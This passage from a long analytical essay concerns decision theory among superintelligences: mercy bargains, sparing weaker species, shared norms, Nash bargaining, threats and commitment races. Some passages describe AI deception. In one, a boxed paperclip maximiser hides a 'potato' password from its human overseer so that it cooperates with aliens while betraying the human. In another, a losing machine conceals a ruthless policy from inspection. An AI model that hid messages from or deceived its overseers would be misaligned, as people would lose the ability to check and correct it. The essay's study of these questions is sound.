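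A machine could also treat different observers differently. Soares imagines that the machine hides a password, "potato", in a part of its mind that the human finds obscure. An alien superintelligence reads the password, understands that the machine cooperates with anyone able to find it, and cooperates in return. The human never notices the password, so the machine betrays the human while still cooperating with its stronger partners.

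The test is easier to pass when the human asks for a smaller share. For a share s, the machine should agree when r₁ × (1−s) is more than r₀, so if s is tiny, the human's choice need only be very slightly sensitive. Soares replies that a superintelligence could become confident enough that the human's choice wasn't sensitive at all. For a single star system, he estimates that it would need about as much evidence as 75 coin tosses provide, which it might get by watching the human look in the wrong place. One commenter on the post accepts his argument for large shares but thinks it doesn't refute the claim that such a machine might spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on people.

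Oesterheld's view appears to conflict with this standard. In a LessWrong post, *invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse wide*, he writes that distant civilisations don't need to be able to check whether anyone helped them, just as a player facing its own copy doesn't need to check the copy's choice. They only need to know beforehand that the other reasons similarly. Both views can be right, since the choices of two copies depend on each other without inspection, while Soares's human and paperclipper reason differently, so only inspection could link their choices. Two superintelligences with different makers fall somewhere in between, and neither can measure their similarity before they meet.

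### What a winner can check

Superintelligences that have not met cannot pass Soares's test by inspection, because they have nothing to inspect. Another commenter on his post doubts that anyone could coordinate in a prisoner's dilemma against a completely random mind. Superintelligences aren't completely random, since all of them are good at pursuing goals and many will have studied games like this one. That is a reason to expect some correlation between their policies, but not nearly enough reason to trust any particular stranger.

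However, the order of events gives the mercy bargain an advantage over the boxed paperclipper. The human must open the box first and can't undo it. In the mercy bargain, neither machine has to trust the other before they meet, and the winner decides last, perhaps with the loser's code and plenty of time to study it. The winner can therefore follow the rule of sparing a defeated machine only if that machine would have spared it.

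This makes the link much easier to establish. Suppose that a fraction f of superintelligences follow the conditional rule, that the rest are ruthless, and that winners read losers perfectly. A machine with the rule gives something up only when it defeats another machine with the rule, and receives something only when such a machine defeats it. Its expected gain is

f × [(1−p) × b − p × c]

The term in brackets represents the original insurance bargain. If that bargain is worth having, the conditional rule is worth adopting for any f above zero, leaving aside the effort of reading the loser. A machine that spares everyone gives something up every time it wins, so it needed d to be above 5 per cent.

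Winners don't have to be perfect at telling merciful losers from ruthless ones either. With even odds, square-root utility, a 1 per cent share and only one machine in a hundred following the rule, the rule is still worth following if winners always recognise a merciful loser and mistake a ruthless one for merciful less than about 16 per cent of the time. Gauthier's constrained maximisers had to judge each other far more accurately because they gave up more by cooperating, relative to what they gained.

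A causal agent can adopt this rule too, because adopting it changes the code that a later winner will read. Each machine's rule depends on what the other would have done, so the two rules refer to each other, as two FairBots do. Exact matching would fail between strangers, but a proof based on Löb's theorem could succeed.

The winner still has to work out what the loser's policy was when the loser had a chance of winning. A machine that sees it is losing can rewrite itself to be merciful, and its code will then look no different from that of a machine that had been merciful all along. The loser or the war may have destroyed any records of the earlier policy. A winner can also be better at building weapons than at reading minds, in which case the loser could hide a ruthless policy from it, much as Soares's paperclipper hides its password.

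Inspection also can't guarantee that f is above zero. If every other superintelligence is ruthless, a machine gains nothing by following the conditional rule, though it loses almost nothing either. A machine that adopts the rule because of a general argument has some evidence that others have adopted it for the same reason. This is the link from similar reasoning again, but here the evidence only has to show that *some* possible winners follow the rule, not that a particular rival does.

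The rule does not specify how a machine should treat those who could never have defeated it. A machine might spare every loser that had a real chance of winning and take everything from the rest. If a stronger machine later defeated it and checked only whether the loser would have spared the winner, it would pass.

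## Why mercy might extend to those who cannot bargain

Suppose 9-tsiak's galaxy contains a species of farmers who have never built a computer. They could never have defeated 9-tsiak, so a promise about what they would do after winning is worth nothing to it. Its chance of being stronger than them is 1, so under the insurance formula, no share, however small, is worth granting them.

A pact among superintelligences therefore leaves the farmers out. Its members could keep every promise to each other and still consume everybody else. If a selfish machine has a reason to spare the farmers, that reason has to come from someone other than the farmers.

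### The chain argument

Several writers on internet forums have suggested that the reason comes from above:

1. Almost any agent may one day meet a stronger one, since it has seen only part of the universe.
2. The stronger agent can find out how the weaker one treated those below it.
3. The stronger agent will treat the weaker one in the same way.
4. An agent that wants a stronger one to spare it should therefore spare the weak, including those with nothing to offer.

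A simple game shows how this could work. Civilisations discover one another in order of strength. At each meeting the stronger one either shares, which gives both sides 2 points, or takes, which gives it 3 and the other side 0. A civilisation in the middle of the chain has two meetings, one as the stronger side and one as the weaker. It gets 3 + 0 = 3 points if everybody takes and 2 + 2 = 4 if everybody shares.

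Now suppose each civilisation shares with the one below if that one shared in its turn, and otherwise takes. Let q be the chance that a stronger civilisation comes along. Sharing is worth 2 + 2q and taking is worth 3, so sharing is better if q is above one half. But if everybody takes, no civilisation gains by being the first to share, because the next one will take from it anyway. A merciful chain could therefore sustain itself, but this argument doesn't establish that one would form.

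The rule as stated also has a gap. Call four successive civilisations A, B, C and D, and suppose that B took from A. Under the rule, C should take from B. But if D looks only at whether C shared, D will take from C. When q is above one half, C does better to ignore the rule and share with B, so B can take from A without being punished. To close the gap, D must excuse C for taking from a civilisation that deserved it. D therefore needs to know what B did to A, whether A had deserved it, and so on back through the chain.

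With this amendment, C benefits from punishing B, since it gets 3 points for taking from B and keeps its good standing with D. People who enforce a norm often end up worse off for it, but a stronger civilisation that withholds mercy keeps more for itself.

The chain also depends on the strongest civilisation not knowing that it is the strongest. If it knows, it will take from weaker ones. If the second strongest knows this too, it can't protect itself by sharing, so it will also take, and the same reasoning applies to each civilisation below it.

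### What sparing the weak costs

The square-root utility function from the insurance model gives a threshold. An agent controls one unit of resources, has a weak species in its power and considers leaving that species a share s. With probability p, nobody stronger ever arrives, and the agent's utility is √(1−s) instead of 1.

If somebody stronger does arrive and takes over, the agent's earlier gift makes no difference to what it ends up with, since it would have lost those resources anyway. It keeps a share s if the newcomer is merciful and nothing otherwise. Let d be the amount by which its own mercy raises the chance that the newcomer will spare it. The expected cost of mercy is p·(1−√(1−s)) and the expected gain is d·(1−p)·√s, so mercy pays when

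p·(1−√(1−s)) < d·(1−p)·√s

At even odds, p and 1−p are equal, so they cancel. With a 1 per cent share, the condition becomes 0.00501 < d × 0.1, so d must be above 0.0501, or about 5 percentage points. The threshold was the same for a secret promise to a rival, because the amounts given and received are the same. But here d depends on how a third party interprets the agent's conduct towards the weak.

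| Chance that nobody stronger arrives | Rise needed with a 1% share | Rise needed with a 0.01% share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| 0.90 | 45 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.99 | impossible | 49.5 points |

These figures are for a single weak species. At even odds, an agent that leaves 1 per cent to each of ten species needs a rise of about 51 points, and with nineteen species no rise would be large enough. Even much smaller gifts can total too much if there are enough species. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, an agent that leaves one star to each of a thousand species, and hopes for one star in return, needs a rise of only about 0.16 points. With a million such species, the policy would leave it worse off even if mercy guaranteed its own survival.

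An agent whose utility is proportional to resources needs d to be greater than p/(1−p), where p is its estimate of its chance of remaining the strongest. If p is 50 per cent, it needs a rise of more than 100 points, so it refuses. If p is 40 per cent, it still needs a rise of about 67 points.

Mercy is worthwhile for the square-root agent if 5 or 6 per cent of the stronger agents it might meet spare only the merciful, and the rest disregard how it treated the weak. That 5-point threshold sounds low, but each of those few agents needs its own reason to care about the farmers.

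### Who would enforce the rule

A stronger agent gains nothing from the farmers' survival. It could follow a narrower rule and spare only merciful agents that had a real chance of beating it. Machines with that rule would never ask 9-tsiak what became of the farmers, so they would add nothing to d. A selfish machine has a reason to ask only if it fears a stronger machine that also asks, and that machine, if selfish, has a reason to ask only if it fears one stronger still that asks too.

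Perhaps the best case for the wider rule is that no agent knows how far below the strongest it stands, so each has reason to want the helpless protected. A machine a billion years older than 9-tsiak could never have lost to it, and 9-tsiak would be as helpless against that machine as the farmers are against 9-tsiak. The narrower rule would let the older machine take everything. It protects 9-tsiak only from rivals it might have beaten, who may not be the ones it has most to fear.

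This argument still doesn't cover everyone. A superintelligence may be unsure whether it is the strongest, but it knows it isn't a buffalo or a mosquito and has no need to insure against being one. It might want to protect every agent that can reason about policies, including the farmers, but no others. People also don't behave as though they had a bargain with buffalo, even though some people think stronger beings may exist.

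Some advocates add that an alliance that accepts the weak will have more members than any other, so joining it is the best long-term bet. But more members don't necessarily make it stronger. A million planets of farmers would add almost nothing to its power to punish a superintelligence. Sceptics have also asked what would hold such an alliance together, since its members want different things and the strongest could leave whenever it liked. Advocates answer that there may be someone stronger than the strongest member too. This repeats the first step of the chain argument, which won't persuade a member that is confident enough that nobody is stronger.

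Finding out who was merciful is also harder in the chain than in the bargain between rivals. In that bargain, the winner had to read the loser's policy. In the chain, it may have to learn what the loser did to a planet long ago, and if the inhabitants were wiped out, none are left to give evidence. Advocates suggest networks of investigators and zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such a proof might show that a program has a certain property, but it can't show whether a planet once had inhabitants.

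### Exploiting the unconditional cooperator

Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* describes a rock marked "cooperate", which a logical agent normally exploits. Farmers who pose no threat to 9-tsiak and can't respond to its policy are in much the same position.

Soares allows one exception. Suppose 10 per cent of the players an agent might meet are rocks, and the other 90 per cent cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, an agent that cooperates with everybody gets 2 points per game. An agent that exploits rocks gets 3 points from each rock but only 1 from each of the other players, because they defect against it. It averages 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 points. In this population the agent should cooperate even with a rock, because the other players' cooperation depends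 on how it treats rocks.

The result doesn't need as many as 90 per cent. Let r be the fraction of rocks and w the fraction of players who punish the exploitation of rocks. The remaining players cooperate with anyone who cooperates with them and don't care about rocks. An agent that exploits rocks then averages

3r + w + 2(1 − r − w) = 2 + r − w

An agent that cooperates with every player gets 2, so sparing the rocks is better when punishers outnumber rocks (w > r). Indifferent players don't affect this comparison. If there are only rocks and punishers, the punishers must be a majority for sparing the rocks to be better.

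This argument gives every meeting equal weight, but Soares points out that some players have much more to offer than others. He weights players by wealth, which for a paperclip maximiser means the paperclips it can expect to gain from them. Suppose one rock controls half of everything the machine could reach, and 99 punishers would each give a cooperative partner 0.1 per cent. The machine gains 50 per cent by robbing the rock and loses only 9.9 per cent when the punishers refuse to deal with it.

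Soares thinks this is roughly the position of people who release a paperclip maximiser without being able to tell whether it will repay them. They are probably rocks, and they control everything the machine could reach from Earth. He doubts that all the aliens it might trade with would together offer half as much. He also doubts that many would punish it on principle for exploiting rocks, since the way to avoid exploitation is to stop being a rock. If many evolved species release such machines carelessly, rocks own much of the universe's wealth, and a machine has even more to gain by exploiting them.

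Soares's logic is sound, but his conclusion depends on a guess about a population that nobody has observed. His argument is also most persuasive for large shares and linear goals, and mercy requires giving up much less than half of everything. An agent whose utility is the square root of its share gains about 0.005 by taking the last 1 per cent from a weak species, but loses 0.1 if a stronger agent takes its own last 1 per cent. If the stakes are otherwise similar, one punisher therefore offsets about twenty rocks for this agent, but only one for a linear paperclip maximiser.

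Soares considers a machine that would gain little toward its goal from the last star system. He grants that a star is easier to get from it than a galaxy, but guesses that the machine would still do better to keep the star. Someone would have to give it something in return, and sympathetic aliens have many other uses for their resources. They might prefer giant gold obelisks, or find that supporting flourishing civilisations takes fewer resources in places where no paperclip maximiser is in charge. This is a good objection to relying on benefactors who care about one particular species. It is weaker against the chain argument, in which what the machine gets in return is the mercy that a stronger agent already grants to anyone who qualifies.

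He does see one way for some of the weak to survive. The machine might scan their brains before killing them and keep the scans in case it meets aliens who will buy them. The aliens might then give the scanned minds somewhere to live. Their survival would depend on an ordinary sale and the aliens' compassion, and the machine would not need a policy of mercy.

To assess Soares's guess, it would help to know whether advanced agents usually have goals with diminishing returns and whether they care how others treat third parties. Many human societies punish cruelty to children and animals, which suggests that evolved agents can come to care about third parties, but one species is a small sample, and the machines humans build may not inherit the attitude. In an informal simulation of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players could die and some were stronger than others, cooperative strategies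 generally outlasted aggressive ones. But players in that game could have reputations for aggression, and agents separated by galaxies might have no reputations.

The Earth's survival is little evidence for or against mercy. Powerful neighbours could be merciful, or there could be none within reach, and if one had consumed the planet, nobody would be here to consider the question.

### The claims of agents that do not exist

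The simulated rival in Alexander's story also argues that 9-tsiak should spare the farmers because they might one day build a superintelligence. That reason would protect only species with a chance of building one. It would also protect them mainly as builders, so once the machine existed, their safety would depend on the machine's goals.

A machine might make this promise out of gratitude or out of fear, and the two arguments are easy to confuse. The argument from gratitude is that every machine owes its existence to older machines that spared its makers, so it should agree to spare others. Suppose that two species are equally likely to build a superintelligence first, and that the first machine can wipe out the other species. If it does, each possible machine has a 50 per cent chance of existing and having everything, which gives it an expected utility of 0.5. If the first machine instead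 lets the second exist and leaves it 1 per cent, each possible machine has an expected utility of about 0.547. This is the original insurance calculation, with p as the chance of being built first.

Insurance against never existing always comes too late. Loquat, a commenter on Slate Star Codex, objected that a machine thinking about the bargain already exists, and nothing it does can undo that. The title of Armstrong's 2017 post in the series *Acausal trade* calls such deals "selling non-existence insurance too late". Another commenter, Chevron, had defended the bargain as a version of Newcomb's problem, but then conceded that a machine that knows it exists is like a player who can already see the money in the box.

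Causal and evidential agents would therefore refuse. An updateless agent might agree if its prior came from before it learned that it existed. The insurance would at least serve 9-tsiak's goal, because a universe in which nobody builds 9-tsiak probably contains very little A. But 9-tsiak never held this prior, since it was never uncertain about whether it would be built. The argument therefore requires an especially strong form of updatelessness. It also requires the older machines' policies to depend on 9-tsiak's.

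The simulated rival appeals to fear instead, by threatening any machine that would have wiped out its makers. 9-tsiak doesn't know which of its possible rivals exist. Those that do could carry out the threat, and it is their possible existence that gives 9-tsiak a reason to comply. In the formula for sparing the weak, they simply add to d. (Whether an agent should ever give in to such a threat is a separate question.)

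Loquat also doubted that a rival would carry it out. A machine that conquers young civilisations may have become very rich that way. The rival would risk destruction in a war for the sake of machines that may never exist and would compete with the rival if they did. This objection is serious when the two are nearly equal, but a far stronger rival would risk little and keep what it takes.

Loquat thought that a selfish machine should make peace with every existing superintelligence and conquer every species that has not yet built one. Loquat compared this to market collusion, in which established firms agree not to compete and keep newcomers out. A pact limited to those able to reciprocate gives existing machines most of the benefits of mercy without creating new rivals. To argue that sparing the farmers is better, a defender of the story has to show that enough existing machines would punish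 a member of the cartel.

Another commenter, suntzuanime, went further and suggested committing to destroy all younger machines and the species that might build them. If every machine did this, a new machine could infer that no older one had reached its makers, so it was probably the oldest. Chevron answered that an older machine might still be on its way from a region whose light had not yet arrived.

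Chevron's reply shows that the policy isn't safe, but following it does tend to make it look sensible. Where all machines are ruthless, waking up is evidence that nobody stronger is nearby. This raises p, and a higher p makes mercy harder to justify. At p = 0.99, a square-root agent would never leave the weak 1 per cent. Where machines are merciful, one can wake up next to a much older neighbour, so waking up is weaker evidence of being first, and mercy remains worthwhile. Either policy could therefore persist once it was common.

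The simulated rival's demand that 9-tsiak also hide from young species is harder to defend. The rival would be angry if vanishing stars had started a religion among its makers and changed their values. A commenter called Seth replied that a machine built by the converted species would have the changed values itself and would owe its existence to the interference. Any policy towards young species causes some machines to be built and prevents others, and only the machines that never exist would have a complaint. Possible machines that owe their existence to interference could make the opposite threat. Leaving young species alone may be the simplest policy to agree on, but the interests of nonexistent machines don't favour it over other policies.

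### Norms in place of trades

If older machines shared a norm against harming the weak, 9-tsiak would not need to work out what each possible rival demanded. Critch's *Acausal normalcy* describes how distant civilisations might come to share one. He thinks norms about respecting boundaries are likely candidates. For him, a boundary can be a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence or a national border, and respecting it means approaching only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. He suggests that aliens should get humanity's consent in some way before visiting Earth.

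Such a norm would protect the farmers, because a species can have a boundary without being able to defend it. Critch thinks many agents could agree to respect boundaries because living things need them to exist and function, but he doesn't argue the point in detail. A group of superintelligences might well agree to respect one another's borders and nobody else's, as empires on Earth sometimes did.

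Critch also addresses the worry that reasoning about norms is circular, since whether an agent should follow one depends on whether others would. He uses a result called Payor's lemma. Let x be "everyone follows the norm", and let □x mean that x is provable. Suppose that the agents are disposed to follow the norm if they can prove that a proof of x would make x true. In symbols, this is □(□x → x) → x. The lemma derives x in six steps:

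1. If x is true, then "□x → x" is true as well.
2. A proof of x can therefore be turned into a proof of "□x → x", so □x → □(□x → x).
3. By assumption, □(□x → x) → x.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □x → x.
5. Step 4 is now proved, so □(□x → x).
6. Steps 3 and 5 give x.

The agents can therefore settle on a norm without simulating each other endlessly, provided they have the disposition that the lemma assumes. But the proof works for any x, including a norm of consuming the weak, so the case for a merciful norm has to come from what agents would find agreeable.

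The philosopher Bostrom (2024) develops a similar idea in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft about how humanity should approach building superintelligence. His "cosmic host" is the entity or set of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might include galactic civilisations, other superintelligences, beings who run simulations, or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite or humanity may live in a simulation.

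The host's members might share norms because advanced civilisations develop similar values, because they interact, or because they model one another's choices. Bostrom also describes how a member could influence places it doesn't control. It can make what it does in its own region depend on its prediction of how a distant agent behaves. If the agent cares about that region, the agent has a reason to behave as the member wants.

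One member might also have no reason to want an agent to behave well except that another member is watching. Bostrom mentions this as a way for members with different goals to coordinate. It would explain why a stronger machine in the chain argument might ask what happened to the farmers even if it doesn't care about them.

Bostrom thinks there are both prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms. The prudential reason is that the host's treatment of an agent may depend on how the agent behaves, and the mercy bargain relies on the same kind of reason. The moral reasons resemble those of a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment who leaves the window open because everyone else wants it open, even if he is strong enough to close it. A selfish machine would ignore the moral reasons. Bostrom connects the two kinds of reason through the veil of ignorance. A moral being might prefer imperfectly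 moral agents to choose before they know their own situation, because self-interest then recommends something closer to what morality requires.

Most of the draft concerns a newcomer's deference to its superiors, not mercy towards its inferiors. Bostrom imagines that a good cosmic citizen would respect other members' interests, but he leaves open how much each interest counts. He lists possibilities including one vote per person, one vote per civilisation and more votes for the more powerful. Billions of farmers would outvote a single machine if each person had one vote, but they would hardly count if the powerful had more. He argues that humanity shouldn't insist on the scheme it finds fairest, so his argument gives a machine a reason to obey the host without establishing that the host would want it to spare anybody.

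A 2026 LessWrong post, *What can we say about the cosmic host*, lists what Bostrom's idea requires. Advanced civilisations must be rational, able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about distant places. Those preferences must give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. Many civilisations might fail one of these tests. Some might hide from all contact, go dormant for billions of years until the universe cools enough for more efficient computing, or not care what happens elsewhere. In the formula for sparing the weak, mercy becomes less attractive both when civilisations never leave home, which increases p, and when they arrive but don't care about the weak, which lowers d.

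The post also distinguishes norms from domination. A norm lasts because several parties expect one another to follow it, while a rule imposed through domination holds only because a stronger party can easily enforce it. Between 9-tsiak and the farmers there is only domination, however 9-tsiak treats them. A norm about how to treat farmers could exist between 9-tsiak and other machines, but only if they are all close enough in strength for each other's expectations to matter. If one machine clearly dominates the rest, what happens to the farmers depends on its preferences.

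Even among equals, the farmers' location could be a problem. According to the post, civilisations might meet only at the edges of the regions they control, and their norms might then cover only what each can verify there. Other machines would notice if 9-tsiak crossed a border, but they might never learn what it did to a planet near the middle of its own territory.

A machine that can't tell what the host wants has another reason to wait. Bostrom suggests that a civilisation could keep its options open until it hears from the host or comes closer to knowing what the host knows. 9-tsiak can still consume the farmers' star later, but if it does so now and then learns that somebody objects, it may not be able to bring the farmers back. By waiting, it gives up the use of one star out of billions. This reason applies only while 9-tsiak expects to learn more, and it protects the farmers only if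 9-tsiak thinks the host is more likely to reward mercy than to punish it.

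## Choosing the terms, and the danger of threats and rival commitments

A machine that has decided whom to spare must still decide how much to leave them. If two machines have square-root utility and even odds of winning, both would prefer a deal to no deal, whatever share it leaves the loser, from almost nothing to almost everything. A machine with a 90 per cent chance of winning would agree to leave the loser up to 4.8 per cent. Neither machine can work out which deal to choose just from knowing that a deal is worthwhile, and they can't talk it over. If each promises mercy only to machines with identical terms, a machine that settles on 1 per cent has no agreement with one that settles on 2 per cent.

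A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Two people who have to pick the same whole number without communicating might both pick 1. Two machines from different galaxies share no customs, but they share mathematics, so a rule that follows from a few simple principles might stand out to both.

### A territory, merged goals or a small share

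A protected territory, such as the loser's own star system, is the easiest term to describe, because a star system has a natural edge and the winner doesn't need to understand what the loser wants to do inside it. Soares shows how hard it could be to understand what another agent wants. He imagines a human who wants a paperclip machine to turn half the universe into diamonds and defines a diamond as four carbon atoms bound in a tetrahedral pattern. The machine objects that this leaves so much open that its best guess might be worth almost nothing to the human. A loser with its own territory could make the diamonds itself, so the winner wouldn't have to guess. But a territory is of little use to a machine that wants as few staples as possible anywhere, and it leaves the winner with a surviving rival nearby.

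In a values handshake, both sides pursue a weighted sum of their goals, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are their utility functions and w₁ and w₂ are the agreed weights. The loser does not have to survive as a separate agent, and the winner can look for outcomes that satisfy both goals at once, such as green staples. But both sides need to use the same weights. Treutlein proves that a group can reach a Pareto optimal outcome, in which no member could do better without making another worse off, only if all its members maximise the same weighted sum.

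His example has two parties in separate places, Alice with 10 units of resources and Bob with 5. Alice gets 1 unit of utility for every unit that either of them spends on her goal. Bob's returns diminish, so x units spent on his goal in one place give him √(2x). If each serves only their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob about 3.2. If both instead maximise Alice's utility plus twice Bob's, each spends 2 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, so Alice gets 11 and Bob gets 4. But if Alice gives Bob's utility a weight of 1 and Bob gives it a weight of 3, Alice spends half a unit on his goal and Bob spends 4.5. Bob still gets 4, but Alice gets only 10, so she gains nothing even though both resolved to merge their goals.

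Giving both parties equal weight doesn't solve the problem, because utility has no natural unit. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by a thousand doesn't change his preferences, but it gives him nearly all the influence over the sum. One could first rescale both utility functions to a common standard, such as equal variance, but Treutlein objects that this can leave some parties worse off than without a deal.

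A minimal share takes the least from the winner, but no number stands out as the obvious choice. The commenter on Soares's post who thought that a machine might devote a little of its resources to people gave a range whose upper end is a million times its lower end. The commenter also warned that such a machine might still kill hundreds of millions of people in a conflict, or do great harm while racing ahead of its competitors. So the terms must also specify when the protection begins.

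### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 for selecting one deal out of many. Let d₁ and d₂ be the utilities that the two sides would get without a deal, which is called the fallback point or disagreement point. Of all the outcomes that both prefer to the fallback, the Nash bargaining solution is the one with the largest value of

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

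Doubling one side's utility numbers doubles this product for every possible deal, so the same deal still has the highest product. The rule therefore avoids the problem of units. It also treats two sides in identical positions the same way. Treutlein thinks it could be a Schelling point for strangers because it follows from a few plausible principles.

Take two machines with square-root utility that agree on their odds. Winning everything is worth 1 to each and losing everything is worth 0, so each machine's fallback is simply its chance of winning. Suppose they consider dividing the resources in fixed proportions, whichever of them turns out stronger. The Nash solution gives these shares:

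| Chance that the first machine would win | First machine's share | Second machine's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.90 | 92% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

In the last row, the likely loser does far better than under mercy, where a favourite with these odds would choose to leave it only 0.01 per cent. The favourite does better too. It gets 99.3 per cent even if it turns out to be weaker, which is worth about 0.996 to it, compared with 0.99 without a deal. But if the likely loser wins, it must hand over 99.3 per cent of what it has won, which is a much harder promise to keep.

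The result also depends on what each side could do to the other without a deal. Suppose the odds are even, but one machine has weapons that would destroy three quarters of all the resources if it were losing. If its rival won, that rival would get only the remaining quarter, which is worth 0.5, so the rival's fallback drops from 0.5 to 0.25. The Nash solution now gives the armed machine about 62 per cent of the resources, even though it never uses the weapons. 9-tsiak planned to build weapons of this kind.

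Nash studied bargaining from such a "threat point" in 1953. Each side first chooses what it would do if talks failed, in order to improve its position in the talks. Treutlein contrasts this with a fallback in which each side just pursues its own goal, and shows that bargaining from the threat point can leave a party worse off than that fallback would. Two strangers who both adopt Nash's formula could therefore still disagree about which fallback to put into it. With more than two parties, some might do better by making a separate deal, and that deal can leave an outsider worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

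### Merging goals when beliefs differ

The table assumes that the machines agree on the odds. If both are too confident of winning, like the two powers in Forethought's model, no fixed division can satisfy them.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied what two parties with different beliefs should ask of a machine they build together. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. The robot's camera will show the cake tinted either red or green. Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the picture is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second arrangement, but no robot that maximises a fixed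 weighted sum of their utilities can carry it out.

Critch proves that any Pareto optimal policy must shift its weights as evidence comes in:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability that the party gave to what the machine observed

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red picture changes the ratio from 1:1 to 9:1 in Alice's favour. In effect they have made a bet, which both accept because each expects to predict better than the other. If they don't agree to shift the weights, they miss a bargain both would have preferred.

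The same rule also applies to the question of who is stronger. Suppose two machines with square-root utility and equal starting weights are each 90 per cent sure of winning. When one wins, the weights move to 9:1 in its favour. The best division by those weights leaves the loser 1.2 per cent, the same share that a machine with a 90 per cent chance of winning would choose for a merciful policy. So when both sides expect to win, an efficient merger of their goals would itself give the loser a small share.

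A merger that keeps settling such bets could eventually leave one party with almost no weight. Five more predictions as bad as the first would reduce its relative weight by another factor of 59,049. The theorem doesn't fix the starting weights, and a policy that ignores one party completely can satisfy it. Critch notes that it doesn't account for what the parties could get without a deal, and that they may have reasons to misreport their beliefs. The theorem also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees, but two machines that have never met can hardly be sure of each other's beliefs.

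### Offers and threats

Suppose one agent tells another, "Do as I ask, or I will do Y." This is an offer to refrain if the first agent would do Y even if no bargain were possible. It is a threat if the first agent would do Y only to put pressure on the other, and would be worse off for doing so. Soares uses "threat" in much the same sense.

By this test, a merciful policy is an offer, and withholding mercy from the merciless isn't a threat, because a selfish winner would take everything by default. But the simulated rival in Alexander's story promises war against any machine that would have wiped out the rival's makers. This is a threat if the rival had no other reason to fight.

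Soares argues that an agent should refuse threats, since agents that give in will attract more of them. Let g be what the threatener gains if the target gives in, k what it costs to carry out the threat, and a the probability that the target gives in. Making the threat pays only if

a × g > (1 − a) × k

If everyone knows that a is zero, the threatener can only lose. Soares applies this to people who hope to control a superintelligence by threatening to run many copies of it later and make them miserable unless it spares humanity. They justify the plan by saying it might work. Soares replies that this justification defeats itself, because people who threaten only in the hope of success have no reason to continue once they see that the machine won't give in.

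Soares's argument is weaker against a threatener that does harm whether or not it gains by it. If it will do harm whatever the target does, the target may as well ignore it. The difficult case is an agent that punishes refusal by temperament, perhaps because of how its species evolved. Soares suspects that a superintelligence should refuse even then, because other agents would otherwise alter their own minds to resemble this one and hide the evidence of the change. He admits that this isn't entirely clear to him.

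Whether refusing is better depends on how many imitators there would be. If an agent would lose 5 units by giving in and 30 by being punished, refusing is better only if one concession would attract more than five further threats. As with his argument about exploiting rocks, the answer depends on a population that nobody has observed.

The two sides may also disagree about what would have happened without a bargain. A machine expanding into the empty space between itself and a neighbour might offer to stop in return for half of the neighbour's metal. The machine says it would have expanded anyway, but the neighbour suspects it started only so that it could demand metal for stopping. Neither can observe what would have happened if bargaining had been impossible. A neighbour that refuses all threats might therefore end up fighting a machine that sincerely believes it made a fair offer.

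### Commitment races

If a firm commitment deters threats, an agent has a reason to commit early. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this incentive can lead to disaster. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how the present situation came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and not retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect.

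In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, as long as the other still has one. If both throw theirs away at the same moment, they crash. Each agent therefore wants to bind itself before it learns that the other has done so. Kokotajlo uses "before" to refer to what an agent knows about the other when it chooses, not to clock time, so two machines can race even if they have never exchanged a signal. An agent that adopts an updateless policy also enters the race, since adopting one amounts to making a great many commitments at once.

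The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), describes a case in which two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource, but neither can verify what the other has done until later. Both lock in the demand, and only then does each discover that the other has done the same.

Suppose that the only alternative is a demand for 40 per cent, that two modest demands lead to an even split, and that two high ones lead to a war that destroys everything. The first number in each cell is the row player's share:

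| | Other demands 60 | Other demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **You demand 60** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **You demand 40** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

If q is the chance that the other side demands 60, a high demand is worth 60 × (1 − q) on average and a modest one is worth 50 − 10q. The high demand is better whenever q is below 20 per cent. Two machines that each put the chance at 10 per cent will therefore both sensibly demand 60, and both will get nothing because their estimates were wrong.

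Well-intentioned commitments can still lead to war. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a rival rule that gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for. Many years later they meet and go to war. For the machines in the earlier table with odds of 75 to 25, the Nash solution gives the favourite 76.9 per cent and the rival rule gives it 76.5 per cent, so they would be fighting over less than half a per cent of the resources.

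One objection is that costly fights and surrenders to threats are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that a machine can bind itself just by altering its code, which people can't do, and that it may care less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to meet many other powerful agents. He argues that the stakes are high enough to justify much more thought about prevention, though he doesn't claim that disaster is likely and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

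### Waiting, conditions and calibrated refusals

Thinking longer before committing would benefit the agents as a group, but each agent gains by committing while the others are still undecided. A compulsory delay, during which no commitment is binding, would help only if every agent observed it, and the agents could still race to commit just before the deadline. Open-minded updatelessness lets an agent revise a commitment when it thinks of a new possibility, but a rival that expects the revision may hold out for it.

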